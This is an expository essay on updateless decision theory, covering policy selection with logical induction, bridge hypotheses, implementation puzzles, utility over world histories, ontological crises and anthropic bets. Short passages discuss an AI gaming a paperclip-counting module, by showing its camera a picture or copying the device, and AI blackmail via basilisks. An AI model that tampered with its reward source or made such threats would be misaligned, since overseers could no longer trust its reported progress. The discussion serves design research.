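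Logical induction, the market of simulated traders that Diffractor considered for UDT1.01, assigns probabilities to statements before there is time to work out whether they are true. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and the method sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A trader that spotted a pattern the prices missed could keep profiting from it, so over time the prices come to reflect every pattern the traders can spot. If they can find no pattern in distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is even" should stay near 50 cents until there is time to calculate the digit.

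Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses this method in two stages. Let Pₙ be the prices after *n* steps of reasoning. The agent stops first at a much earlier step, *f*(*n*), and uses the prices there to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as its input and returns an action:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}[\,U\mid\text{the agent uses }\pi\,]\qquad\text{action}=\pi^*(P_n)$$

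The results of later calculation now play the role that observations play in Dai's theory. Demski suggests log *n*, among other options, for *f*(*n*). Using base 2, an agent that can reason for a million steps would choose its policy after about 20 steps.

This agent solves the five-and-ten problem over a long series of similar decisions. It sometimes tries other policies at moments the early stage can't predict, so it can't keep believing that the $10 bill is worth nothing.

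Policy selection also helps an agent that is harmed by its own ability to predict. Soares and Fallenstein recount a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human writes 9, reasoning that the agent is a powerful predictor and will adapt. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1.

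Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent has more computing time than the predictor. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did, treat the contents of the closed box as settled, and take both boxes. A predictor that reasons well enough in general terms will expect this and leave the box empty. With policy selection, the agent chooses early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The agent then does best by committing to one box, whatever it calculates later. Demski takes this as support for using conditioning rather than special counterfactuals. If the agent goes back to before it knew its decision, it can treat the world almost as a function of its policy. But each stage of reasoning gives a different function, and none of them is the correct one.

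### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, it asks for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on even. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even, which means an odd digit was never possible, whereas the coin could have landed tails.

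There is still a case for paying, because an agent that faced 100 such offers on unrelated digits, about half of them odd, would gain roughly $495,000 from a policy of paying. Under policy selection, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate.

It is hard to decide how early that stage should be. With these payoffs, the agent pays whenever its early beliefs give "odd" a probability above 1/101. Suppose the predictor instead promises $10,000 if 17 × 23 is even and asks for $100 if it is odd. A person sees at once that the product of two odd numbers is odd, and refuses to pay. An agent that chose its policy before it had learned to multiply might give each answer a probability of one half, and it would pay. The two offers differ only in how much calculation it takes to find the answer. A predictor that did the arithmetic first could choose to make only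 offers that lose the agent money.

An agent that chooses later will avoid such mistakes, but it will also know more of the digits and so refuse more offers that were worth accepting in advance. Demski describes this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays when the digit is easier to calculate has to take crazier possibilities seriously and takes longer to settle on sensible policies. Policy selection includes no guidance on choosing *f*. A commenter proposed letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one, but then the designer has to choose when that stage ends. The commenter thought that an agent that chooses too early may hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that chooses too late may miss chances to cooperate.

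According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and because they more often fail to coordinate with one another.

It is also easy to build an agent that is updateless about the wrong thing. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was updateless about which logical theory was true, but not about the results of computations, such as the digits of pi.

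Löb's theorem causes trouble for policy selection too. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing on purpose is therefore safe. But if the agent could prove that crossing ends badly, it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed end badly. So if "crossing ends badly" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore doesn't cross on purpose. Choosing an earlier policy stage only postpones this, because any stage that keeps growing with *n* will eventually include the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. A commenter doubted it and asked what would happen to a trader that started with 90% of the market's money and bet on crossing. Demski expected the trader to go broke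 as soon as the proof appeared.

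## Has the bridge been removed, or only moved?

Even if someone had solved the problem of spurious proofs, so that a UDT agent could reliably work out what would follow from each of its policies, Yudkowsky wouldn't have considered the question of bridges closed. When Dai suggested in March 2014 that UDT had already solved Bensinger's problem, Yudkowsky replied with a list of questions that UDT leaves open. Some concern bridges, and others concern the rest of naturalized induction, which Dai had taken to be a narrower problem.

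### Fixed inputs and outputs

The version of UDT that Yudkowsky could write as an equation maximises over maps from sensory sequences to actions. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a sensory sequence or an action, so the equation seems to contain the kind of boundary that Bensinger criticised in AIXI.

Dai didn't see the difficulty. A UDT agent would have a preprocessor that turns its sensor readings into some digital format, and any format would do. The agent would then apply its map to the result. Dai asked whether this counted as a predetermined boundary, and why an agent would ever need to work without one.

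A short argument supports Dai about the format. Let *e* be an encoding that turns each reading *d* into a string *e(d)*, and never turns two readings into the same string. For every rule *g* from readings to outputs, there is then a policy *f* on strings that produces the same behaviour, with *f(e(d)) = g(d)*. If nothing else in the world depends on the strings, then

$$\max_f V(f\circ e)=\max_g V(g)$$

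The right-hand side doesn't mention *e*, so the best policy is worth the same under every such encoding.

An encoding that merges readings, however, can rule out the best policy. In the umbrella example, that policy was worth 5.9. If the preprocessor produced the same string after a clear dawn and a cloudy one, the walker could do no better than always take the umbrella, which is worth 5. The designer can label the readings in any way, but still decides which physical events the agent can respond to.

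The map is therefore only half of a Cartesian boundary. It fixes the inputs and outputs in advance, as AIXI's design does, but on Slepnev's account the world programs don't need a matching boundary between agent and environment.

### Recoding the senses

Suppose the agent's code S receives 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A second machine receives the opposite inputs, and its program T flips them back, so that T(*x*) = S(1 − *x*). If S presses a button on input 1, then T presses its button on input 0, so both do so when the lamp is on. The agent can coordinate with the second machine without deciding whether 0 or 1 really means "on".

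Yudkowsky agreed that Dai's mathematical intuition module ought to detect such connections, and that this would remove one free choice from the bridging rules. But he objected that nobody had such a module. Every theory that treats a decision as the output of an algorithm has this problem, but Yudkowsky didn't think that made it less serious.

The lamp example gives the equation linking T to S, but in a physical world the module has to find it. If inputs are eight bits long, there are 8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920 ways to recode them just by reordering the bits and flipping some of them. The number of all one-to-one recodings has 507 digits. An agent with bridge hypotheses would face the same range of possibilities, so UDT doesn't make the search harder, but it doesn't provide a search method either.

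### Which worlds belong in the prior?

UDT can run on any prior, so it doesn't determine which worlds the agent should consider. Dai agreed that this was an unsolved problem. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed including all mathematical structures by default. Dai's reasons were that they might all physically exist, and that people might care about them directly whether or not they do. The agent's preferences would then apply to combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent would try to improve all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

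In 2014, another participant asked what would happen to an agent whose world models consist of quarks and leptons if physicists discovered that these have smaller parts. An agent that considers every mathematical structure avoids this problem because its list already includes a world with the smaller parts. But the structures on the list have no weights, and there is no obvious way to spread a total weight of 1 over all of mathematics.

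The alternative is to apply Solomonoff's weights, which halve with each additional bit of program length, to programs that generate whole worlds. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, took this approach. It leaves out worlds that no program can generate, but it supplies definite weights.

When the weights apply to worlds rather than to sensory data, they no longer depend on the length of a bridging rule. A program that outputs a robot's camera data has to include the laws of physics and directions to the camera, which are in effect a bridging rule. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits in each of two worlds, while the directions take 100 bits in one and 400 in the other. Solomonoff's original method favours the first world by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ before any data arrive. A prior over worlds weights them equally because it doesn't count the directions.

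The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in, and UDT is especially sensitive to that choice. Suppose the two worlds in counterfactual mugging are separate programs instead of two results of a fair coin toss. Paying is the better policy if the rewarding world has more than 1/101 of the total weight. If its program is six bits longer than the other world's, its share is 1/65 and the agent pays. If it is seven bits longer, the share is 1/129 and the agent refuses. A single letter of ordinary text takes eight bits, so a trivial change to the programming language could reverse the decision. An updating agent would discard the rewarding world after being asked for the money, so the difference in length wouldn't affect its decision.

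UDT's lack of a specified prior is not a reason to prefer bridge hypotheses, since an agent that uses them also needs a prior. But it means UDT can't be a complete solution to naturalized induction, which includes choosing a prior.

### Adding a sensor

Yudkowsky answered Dai's question about boundaries with a case in which the inputs change. Suppose an agent with a one-bit camera and two possible outputs has compared its four policies and chosen one. Someone then adds a one-bit microphone, so there are now four inputs and sixteen policies, and the chosen policy has no entry for "camera 0, microphone 1". The agent could use one of the four policies that ignore the microphone, but then the microphone would be useless.

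One solution is to choose a map for all finite strings at the start. The prior would include worlds in which someone later adds a microphone, and the map would already have entries for the signals it sends. This leaves UDT1.1 unchanged in principle, but the agent must plan its response to every possible future sensor in one computation, which no real machine could do.

Otherwise, the agent can treat the upgrade as building a successor with more inputs and a larger map. It then has to judge, without working out all the successor's choices in advance, whether they will be good. Suppose both agents act only on what they can prove in the same formal system. To trust the successor, the agent needs to prove "if the successor's system proves that an act is good, then it is good". This is a statement about the reliability of the agent's own system. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it only for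 acts it can already prove to be good. It could trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

There has been some progress since 2014. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues prove some positive results themselves, but their theorem for UDT1.0 requires the agent to know how good its best joint choice is before finding it. An agent that hasn't yet learned what a microphone can detect may not know this.

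Yudkowsky thought a bridge hypothesis would fit this case more naturally. The AI could treat any event in its memory as an observation and update on it, so a new sensor would just be another set of memory cells whose meaning it had to learn. A footnote to *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* adds that bridges can also link one sense to another, as in "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate" (a banana flavour). An agent could use such links to interpret a microphone's signals by comparing them with the camera's.

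This is the best argument in the exchange for keeping bridge hypotheses, but it is about convenience. A UDT agent can represent uncertainty about the microphone as uncertainty about wiring, as in the inverted-wire example, but it lacks a practical way to extend its policy. Yudkowsky allowed that UDT and a theory of trustworthy successors might fit together, but called it a big assumption that combining them would raise no new problems.

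### When does a reduction count as a solution?

Dai's general defence was that one can solve a problem by reducing it to another that has to be solved anyway. This defence would fail if the reduction didn't work or if the other problem turned out to be avoidable. Otherwise, the first problem needs no separate work.

Yudkowsky described UDT as possibly having reduced one aspect of one aspect of a large problem to another unsolved problem, and didn't use the word "solved" for this. Bensinger accepted that merging problems can be progress, but only if the merged problem is easier or the merger leads to an important insight. Otherwise, one could merge every problem in designing a safe AI into the problem of choosing its utility function or its policy, and call them all solved.

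Bensinger also questioned how much it helps that any capable AI must solve the other problem. An AI with bad goals might find some way to reason about its own hardware, but designers who want a safe and understandable machine might be unable to use its method, even if they knew it.

On bridges, Dai's reduction meets Bensinger's standard. It replaces a question about an agent's experiences with one that arises for any computer, including Dai's machine for testing Fermat's Last Theorem. That is an insight, even if it doesn't give designers a method.

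The reduction is less convincing for the rest of Yudkowsky's list. One item was how an agent can reason with a model much smaller than the world, using tables and people instead of atoms. Dai thought the answer might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting probability theory to produce the one correct prior. A theory of logical uncertainty would probably require too much computation, so one would need a version that requires less, and then a further discovery about how to describe the same world at several levels.

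The disagreement was partly about the name of the problem. Dai suggested that solving everything on Yudkowsky's list would get researchers most of the way to a general AI, while Yudkowsky considered solving the list one small part of that task. Someone who uses "naturalized induction" for the whole list can therefore accept Dai's argument about bridges and still deny that UDT solves naturalized induction.

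### Is there a fact about which algorithm a machine runs?

Dai's reduction assumes that there are facts about which physical systems carry out which computations. Dai later explained that the theory describes the agent as an algorithm because an AI can know its own source code, S, and so can define the consequences of a choice as whatever follows from "S outputs X". Even a superintelligence couldn't know every detail of itself as a physical object. A critic replied that algorithms are only abstractions that people use to describe physical processes. Dai admitted not knowing how to apply the theory to people, who don't know their own source code, and suspected for this reason that the approach might be wrong.

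In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the much stronger claim that a rock implements any machine that has finitely many states and no inputs. For example, suppose a machine switches between two states, A and B, once a minute. By Putnam's argument, a rock does the same from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label all its conditions in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the others B, which gives the sequence ABABABA. John Searle argued similarly that a wall could be running the word processor WordStar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, such arguments depend on the assumption that any mapping from physical states to computational states is good enough.

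If they were right, the question "where in this world is my algorithm running?" would have the useless answer "everywhere".

The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the rock matches only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, it would also have to make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have left state A for a condition with no label.

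Chalmers shows that this reply needs strengthening. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it can implement every machine that takes no inputs. Inputs make the task harder, but a system that has such a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs implements every finite machine whose input-output behaviour matches its own. For example, such a system that always outputs 0 would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

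Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another as the computation specifies. Fake implementations remain logically possible, but they grow too fast to be physically feasible. One with three parts would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. Whether a system meets these conditions is objective, though the same system can meet them for several computations at once.

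### Calculators with different notation

The philosopher William MacAskill used this debate to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be calculating the negative of each answer, or the same answers in a country where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill argues that the physical process doesn't determine which. There would then be no fact about whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs your algorithm, and so no fact about how many boxes to take.

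Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish this kind of uncertainty, about how to interpret a system's states, from uncertainty about how to group its physical states. For example, suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes "and" if we read only high voltage as 1, but "or" if we also read medium voltage as 1. In *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Shagrir examines whether any theory of implementation can avoid such double results.

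A version of Newcomb's problem with a foreign predictor shows that a UDT agent doesn't need to settle either question. The predictor runs a program that always writes a note stating the opposite of what the agent outputs. A machine then reads the note and either fills the closed box or leaves it empty, depending on its wiring.

| The machine fills the closed box if the note reads | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
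|---|---|---|
| "two boxes" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| "one box" | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The agent should take one box with the first wiring and both boxes with the second. It needs to know that the note is always the opposite of its output and how the machine responds to the note, but not what the note means or whether the predictor is running the same algorithm. Similarly, an agent whose code computes "and" can prove that a lamp wired to light up only at high voltage depends on the gate as its code specifies. One whose code computes "or" can prove something equally true about a lamp that also lights up at medium voltage.

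Putnam's rock is as harmless as Bensinger's apricot universe, because it would behave the same way whatever S output. Only the labels we need to match it to S would change. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that we could just as well match the steps of a computation to the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The integers contribute nothing to such a mapping, which only lists the steps of the computation.

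### Where the question returns

These replies depend on interpreting "if S had a different output" correctly. Suppose S returns 1 on some input, and a pebble on a distant planet has its white side up. If the world program is deterministic, both facts follow from that program and S's code. In ordinary logic, any two provable statements are equivalent, so a strong enough formal system proves "S returns 1 if and only if the pebble has its white side up". An agent that used this equivalence to choose its output would conclude that it could turn the pebble over by returning 0.

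This is the problem of spurious proofs again, and also a logical version of Putnam's argument. The pebble matches S on one occasion, just as the rock matches one run of the machine. Ruling out the pebble requires something like Chalmers's condition that the match would also hold in other circumstances. The predictor's program meets this condition because its forecasts would differ for different agents, but the pebble would lie the same way whichever agent was deciding.

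However, UDT can't simply adopt Chalmers's full account. Chalmers excludes most false implementations by comparing internal parts, but Dai wants an agent to take account of differently written programs that always give the same answer as S, so only the inputs and outputs have to match. This is still a very demanding test for a complex agent. If the agent has 20 bits of input and one bit of output, there are 2^1,048,576 possible maps, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. But an agent with one bit of each has only four possible maps, and countless light switches implement the same one it does.

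Should such a simple agent choose as if it controlled all those switches? MacAskill raises a similar worry with an example in which a process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as someone's decision algorithm. Under the theory, imagining a different decision would mean imagining a different economy, which seems irrelevant to the choice. A defender could accept this result if the economy really depended on the decision in this way, but nobody can tell whether it does without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

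In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski replied that other decision theories also have trouble with agents that are physical programs and can prove too much about themselves. Demski added that UDT's standard of success, the highest expected value by its own prior, is perfectly clear for single-player games. This is true, but the description of such a game already marks which decisions belong to the player, and an agent in an unlabelled world has to work that out.

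### Hypotheses, rules and boundaries

The case for UDT supports the claim that an agent can do without bridge hypotheses. If an agent has a prior over whole worlds and a sound way to judge what depends on its policy, it doesn't need separate hypotheses about its experiences, with their own probabilities. It doesn't even have to decide which of its copies it is. Soares goes further in *Notes on can you control the past*, arguing that if your algorithm runs in several places, there is no additional fact about which one is you.

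The claim that UDT needs no bridging rules at all is harder to defend. UDT includes no rule about the agent's data, but Dai concluded only that an agent needs no bridging hypotheses specific to agents and their experiences. The agent still needs a general standard for when a physical process depends on a computation, and that standard has to include the chip and the predictor but exclude the rock and the pebble. It serves much of the same purpose as a bridging rule, though it applies to calculators as much as to minds. Nobody has stated the standard fully, so nobody can yet show that it contains no hidden rule about which physical states count as the agent's.

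UDT still has a boundary, because a UDT agent chooses among maps from a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of outputs, and its designers decide which sensors supply those inputs. Slepnev's account removes the need to draw the same boundary in the world program. This lets an agent understand that its hardware can break, but it doesn't specify how the agent should extend its policy when someone installs a microphone.

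## What must the utility function carry instead?

Once a UDT agent has worked out what each world program would do under each policy, it still has to evaluate each result. In McAllister's formal statement, the utility function applies to the world programs' execution histories. AIXI needs much less, because each percept includes a numerical reward and AIXI only has to add the rewards up.

Slepnev raised the difficulty in the comment where he explained how UDT could do without bridging rules, and called it roughly the opposite of Bensinger's problem. UDT's utility function is a closed mathematical expression, with no variable for the agent's perceptions. If the agent is to make paperclips, someone has to write a formula that counts the paperclips in a history of the world's basic physics. Nobody knows how to do this. People recognise paperclips by sight and touch, and have never had to say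 which arrangements of quantum fields are paperclips.

The designer of a UDT agent needs a rule that matches physical states to the things the agent should value, even though the agent may not need one that matches physical states to its experiences. In Cai's grid, "count the grey tiles" would be a one-line function, because that world is made of tiles. In a cellular automaton large enough to hold a paperclip factory, a paperclip might be a pattern of billions of cells. The utility function would have to accept every variation that still counts as a paperclip and reject scraps of wire.

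### A module that counts paperclips

A commenter suggested building a device that recognises and counts paperclips, and defining utility as the device's output. To discourage tampering, the utility function would assign a huge penalty to any history in which someone had altered how the device works, or in which the agent couldn't prove that nobody had.

The penalty protects the device but not the scene in front of it, so an agent could fill the camera's view with a picture of a million paperclips without damaging the device. Slepnev wouldn't have built an AI on this idea, because the AI might hijack the device's inputs instead of doing anything useful.

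Slepnev also pointed out that a closed formula can't just refer to "my perceptions". It needs a mathematical model of how an agent comes to have them, and the model has to cover cases in which someone copies the device. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If it wins, the agent buys 100 paperclips and copies the device until a million of them are counting the same pile. If it loses, there is one device and no paperclips. Without the copying, the expected count would be 0.0001. If the formula adds up the readings of all the copies, an agent would do better to copy the device than to make paperclips, because copying raises the expected count to 100 without changing the expected number of paperclips.

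*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a different defence against self-deception. The agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility depends on objects in the model instead of raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by holding a picture in front of its camera, as long as the model represents it as a picture. The designer describes the valued objects in advance, and the agent looks for structures in its model that fit the description. According to the paper, there may be none, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, and the method needs some assumptions about the environment. UDT requires more of the description, which has to fit the right structures in every world program that the agent's policy affects.

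### One language, many worlds

Another participant suggested stating preferences in an ordinary language and interpreting the language separately in each world. Let *F*(*m*, φ) be whatever the expression φ refers to in the world model *m*. For example, *F*(*m*, "me") is a collection of billiard balls if *m* is Newtonian, and a region of a wavefunction if *m* is quantum mechanical. The designer writes down "vanilla is better than chocolate" once, and *F* turns it into a preference about each model's contents.

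The participant saw a practical advantage in being able to leave *F* unevaluated for a given model until that model mattered, much as people start with vague concepts and make them precise when they need to. A UDT agent can't postpone as much, because it never discards a world by updating. In counterfactual mugging, it still has to evaluate the world in which the coin landed the other way.

Slepnev replied that the big problem is defining *F*. *F* is also hard to distinguish from a bridging rule when φ is "me" or "what I see". When φ is "paperclip", *F* does a similar job for preferences, and a mistake there may be worse because no observation will contradict a faulty definition of paperclips, whereas an agent with a faulty bridge hypothesis can notice that its predictions fail.

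Another option is to write a utility function that covers every computable kind of world. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a post about giving AIXI goals of this sort, thought this would work if the agent ran on an impossibly powerful computer and its environment on an ordinary one. The commenter doubted it would work in the more realistic case where the environment is at least as complex as the agent, since the function may not cover such a world.

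### When the world model changes

Agents that do update meet the same difficulty later, when they replace one model with a better one. In an ontological crisis, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the objects an agent values turn out to be missing from better models of the world. The term comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a set temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the function no longer applies to anything.

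De Blanc's remedy is to translate. If *U* gives utilities to the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then the utility of a new state *s* is

$$U'(s)=\sum_{t}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$$

To find φ, de Blanc's program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating back should give nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent senses.

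De Blanc tested this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends, the second position to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle position to the old second and third with probabilities of about one half each. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct.

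The answer would be less obvious if the robot had valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same map would give the five new positions values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so a step at either end would be worth twice as much as a step in the middle. Someone might prefer equal steps of 0.75, and the robot's original goal doesn't determine which is right.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on bridging rules, which UDT was supposed to do without. Each model's rule is a table of what the agent senses in each state, and the program uses these tables to match the two models.

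A UDT agent with a fixed list of worlds never replaces the list, so it never faces an ontological crisis. Instead, its designer must settle how to value all of those worlds before switching it on. De Blanc also considers this approach, in which a programmer would specify utilities for one model that people understand and a procedure would translate them to all the others in advance. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the problem by valuing only percepts, but finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

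### Asking a simulated person

Slepnev thought the solution might require some version of indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal as whatever a specified process would work out. Christiano (2012) offered in *A formalization of indirect normativity* what he believed was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible to pursue without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that the definition places a mathematical model of one person's brain in a specified environment, where the person can think for a very long time. The AI's utility function is whatever they finally settle on.

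This suits UDT because the definition is a closed formula. A simulated brain in a simulated room is a computation that makes no reference to the AI's senses, and its result is a mathematical fact. Slepnev remarked that the idea can be seen as a way of asking the AI to figure out *F*. The simulated person, rather than the designer, then has to define a paperclip in terms of quantum fields, or find someone or something that can.

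It isn't clear that an AI could use such a definition. The computation would take far too long to run, so the AI would have to predict its result by reasoning. Christiano later gave this as one concern about the 2012 version. Another was that it relies on hypothetical people in a situation very unlike any real person's.

Slepnev considered the approach broken and perhaps beyond repair. Slepnev's 2013 post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, withholds the argument because it involved "basilisks", a topic then banned on LessWrong. Basilisks are ideas that supposedly expose anyone who thinks about them to blackmail by powerful agents, such as future AIs. In the discussion under the post, Christiano agreed that Slepnev had found a weakness. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail threatens any AI that reasons about logical dependence and has no way to make threats against it pointless, however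 its designers define its goals. Nesov thought that people inside the simulation could notice whatever problems people outside can notice now, and avoid bargaining until they were ready. But Nesov also thought that the AI evaluating the definition might lose a bargaining contest first, and in effect abandon the goal. Readers can't weigh the argument because nobody has stated it in public, but Yudkowsky's reply suggests that much of the danger comes from the decision theory and would remain with a different goal.

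### The search for UDT-AIXI

If goals shouldn't be defined in terms of physics, one could try giving UDT a utility function over perceptions instead. Nesov called this hypothetical agent UDT-AIXI. He and Slepnev looked for a good definition for some time but didn't find one.

One sketch assigns Solomonoff's weights to world programs. For each policy, it keeps the worlds whose history depends on which policy the agent follows, finds the agent's reward channel in each, and adds up the weighted rewards the agent receives under that policy. The policy with the highest total is chosen. Slepnev objected that the resulting agent would be uncomputable, and so couldn't find itself in a computable world. The reply was that the sketch defines the right action and isn't meant to be run as a program.

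The sketch is harder to apply to a world that contains several instances of the agent, because they may follow the same policy and still receive different rewards. Suppose that under one policy a single instance gets a reward of 3. Under another, the agent arranges to be copied, and the two instances get 2 each. The second policy is better if the world's utility is the sum of the rewards (4 versus 3), but worse if it is their average (2 versus 3). The participant who proposed the sketch suspected that the notion of a reward-seeking agent might break down here.

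In 2014, Kosoy answered Slepnev's request for a definition with *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. The post starts from Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest, and tries to remove the measure's Cartesian boundary. Kosoy says the model allows utility over perceptions. Kosoy soon found problems with the model and published a replacement that used a different theory of logical uncertainty.

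### Which observer am I?

The question of how to combine several instances also arises for people. Someone can be unsure which of several observers in a world they are, even when they know everything about the world. This is called self-locating uncertainty, and the standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, the experiment is over. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know the day or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed tails?

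*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) describes the two usual answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and treats herself as a random observer within whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats herself as randomly selected from all possible observers.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Total for tails |
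|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both answers have some appeal. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking seems to give her no new evidence about the coin. But if she then learns that it is Monday, her probability of heads becomes (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 under self-sampling and 1/2 under self-indication.

Armstrong asks what Beauty should do instead. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will buy every time or never. Suppose that she cares about the total gained over all her awakenings. Buying costs *x* once after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails, so its value is

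$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

This is positive when *x* is below 2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the two gains after tails count as one:

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

She should now buy only when *x* is below 1/2. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary probability, and neither requires Beauty to decide what day it is. She behaves as if tails had a probability of 2/3 if she adds, and 1/2 if she averages.

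UDT gives the same results without adding anything to the theory. The two awakenings after tails give the agent the same input, so its policy has one output for both, and the utility function determines whether the gains from the two are added together. Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as the version of UDT for such problems.

It is also hard to infer Beauty's beliefs from her bets. Suppose she wants the highest total. If she uses self-sampling and takes into account that she will choose alike at both awakenings, she pays up to 2/3. If she uses self-indication and counts only the ticket in front of her, she also pays up to 2/3. If she uses self-indication and counts both tickets as well, her limit is the solution of

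$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23\cdot2(1-x)=0$$

which is 4/5. At a price of 0.75 she would buy, and lose an average of 0.125 per experiment, because she would have counted the second awakening twice.

### Selfish observers and very large populations

In a variant of the problem, a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. The two, whom Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, may not care about each other. Armstrong finds that the price a selfish person should pay depends on what selfishness means.

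If Beauty cares only about one particular body, buying is worth ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), because heads and tails are equally likely and she exists only half the time after heads. She therefore pays up to 2/3. If she instead cares about whoever the machine creates after heads, because that person is psychologically the same as her, buying is worth ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), and she pays up to 1/2.

These cases need more assumptions than the original one. On Sunday, Beauty can commit her later selves to a plan, but here nobody exists before the machine runs to make such a commitment. Armstrong therefore assumes that the history behind a problem makes no difference to the right choice. For selfish people, Armstrong also assumes that two problems call for the same choice if they have the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities. Armstrong acknowledges that a causal theorist could reject this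 because it treats the copies' choices as linked.

The selfish versions involve indexical values, which UDT's definition of utility excludes. A formula can add up or average the gains of everyone in a history. But to express "the gain that comes to me", it would need a rule for picking out one body or one stream of experience, and that would be a bridging rule.

The averaging agent has a similar problem of deciding whom to include. If it averages over its copies and Ω other people who aren't offered tickets, its highest price is

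$$x=\frac{2(1+\Omega)}{4+3\Omega}$$

This is 1/2 when there is nobody else, about 0.65 with ten others, and close to 2/3 in a large population. Believers in self-sampling have long had to choose a "reference class", the set of observers one might have been, and larger classes bring their answers closer to those of self-indication. Armstrong replaces this choice with a choice of whom to care about, which people are used to disagreeing about.

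Treating the matter as one of values also explains an otherwise absurd bet. In Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists don't know whether the universe is small or enormously larger. A philosopher who accepts self-indication ignores their experiments and offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher should then bet at even odds, because they count only their own winnings. If the philosopher wants the highest total for everyone, the long odds make sense, because in the large universe a trillion trillion people win the same bet.

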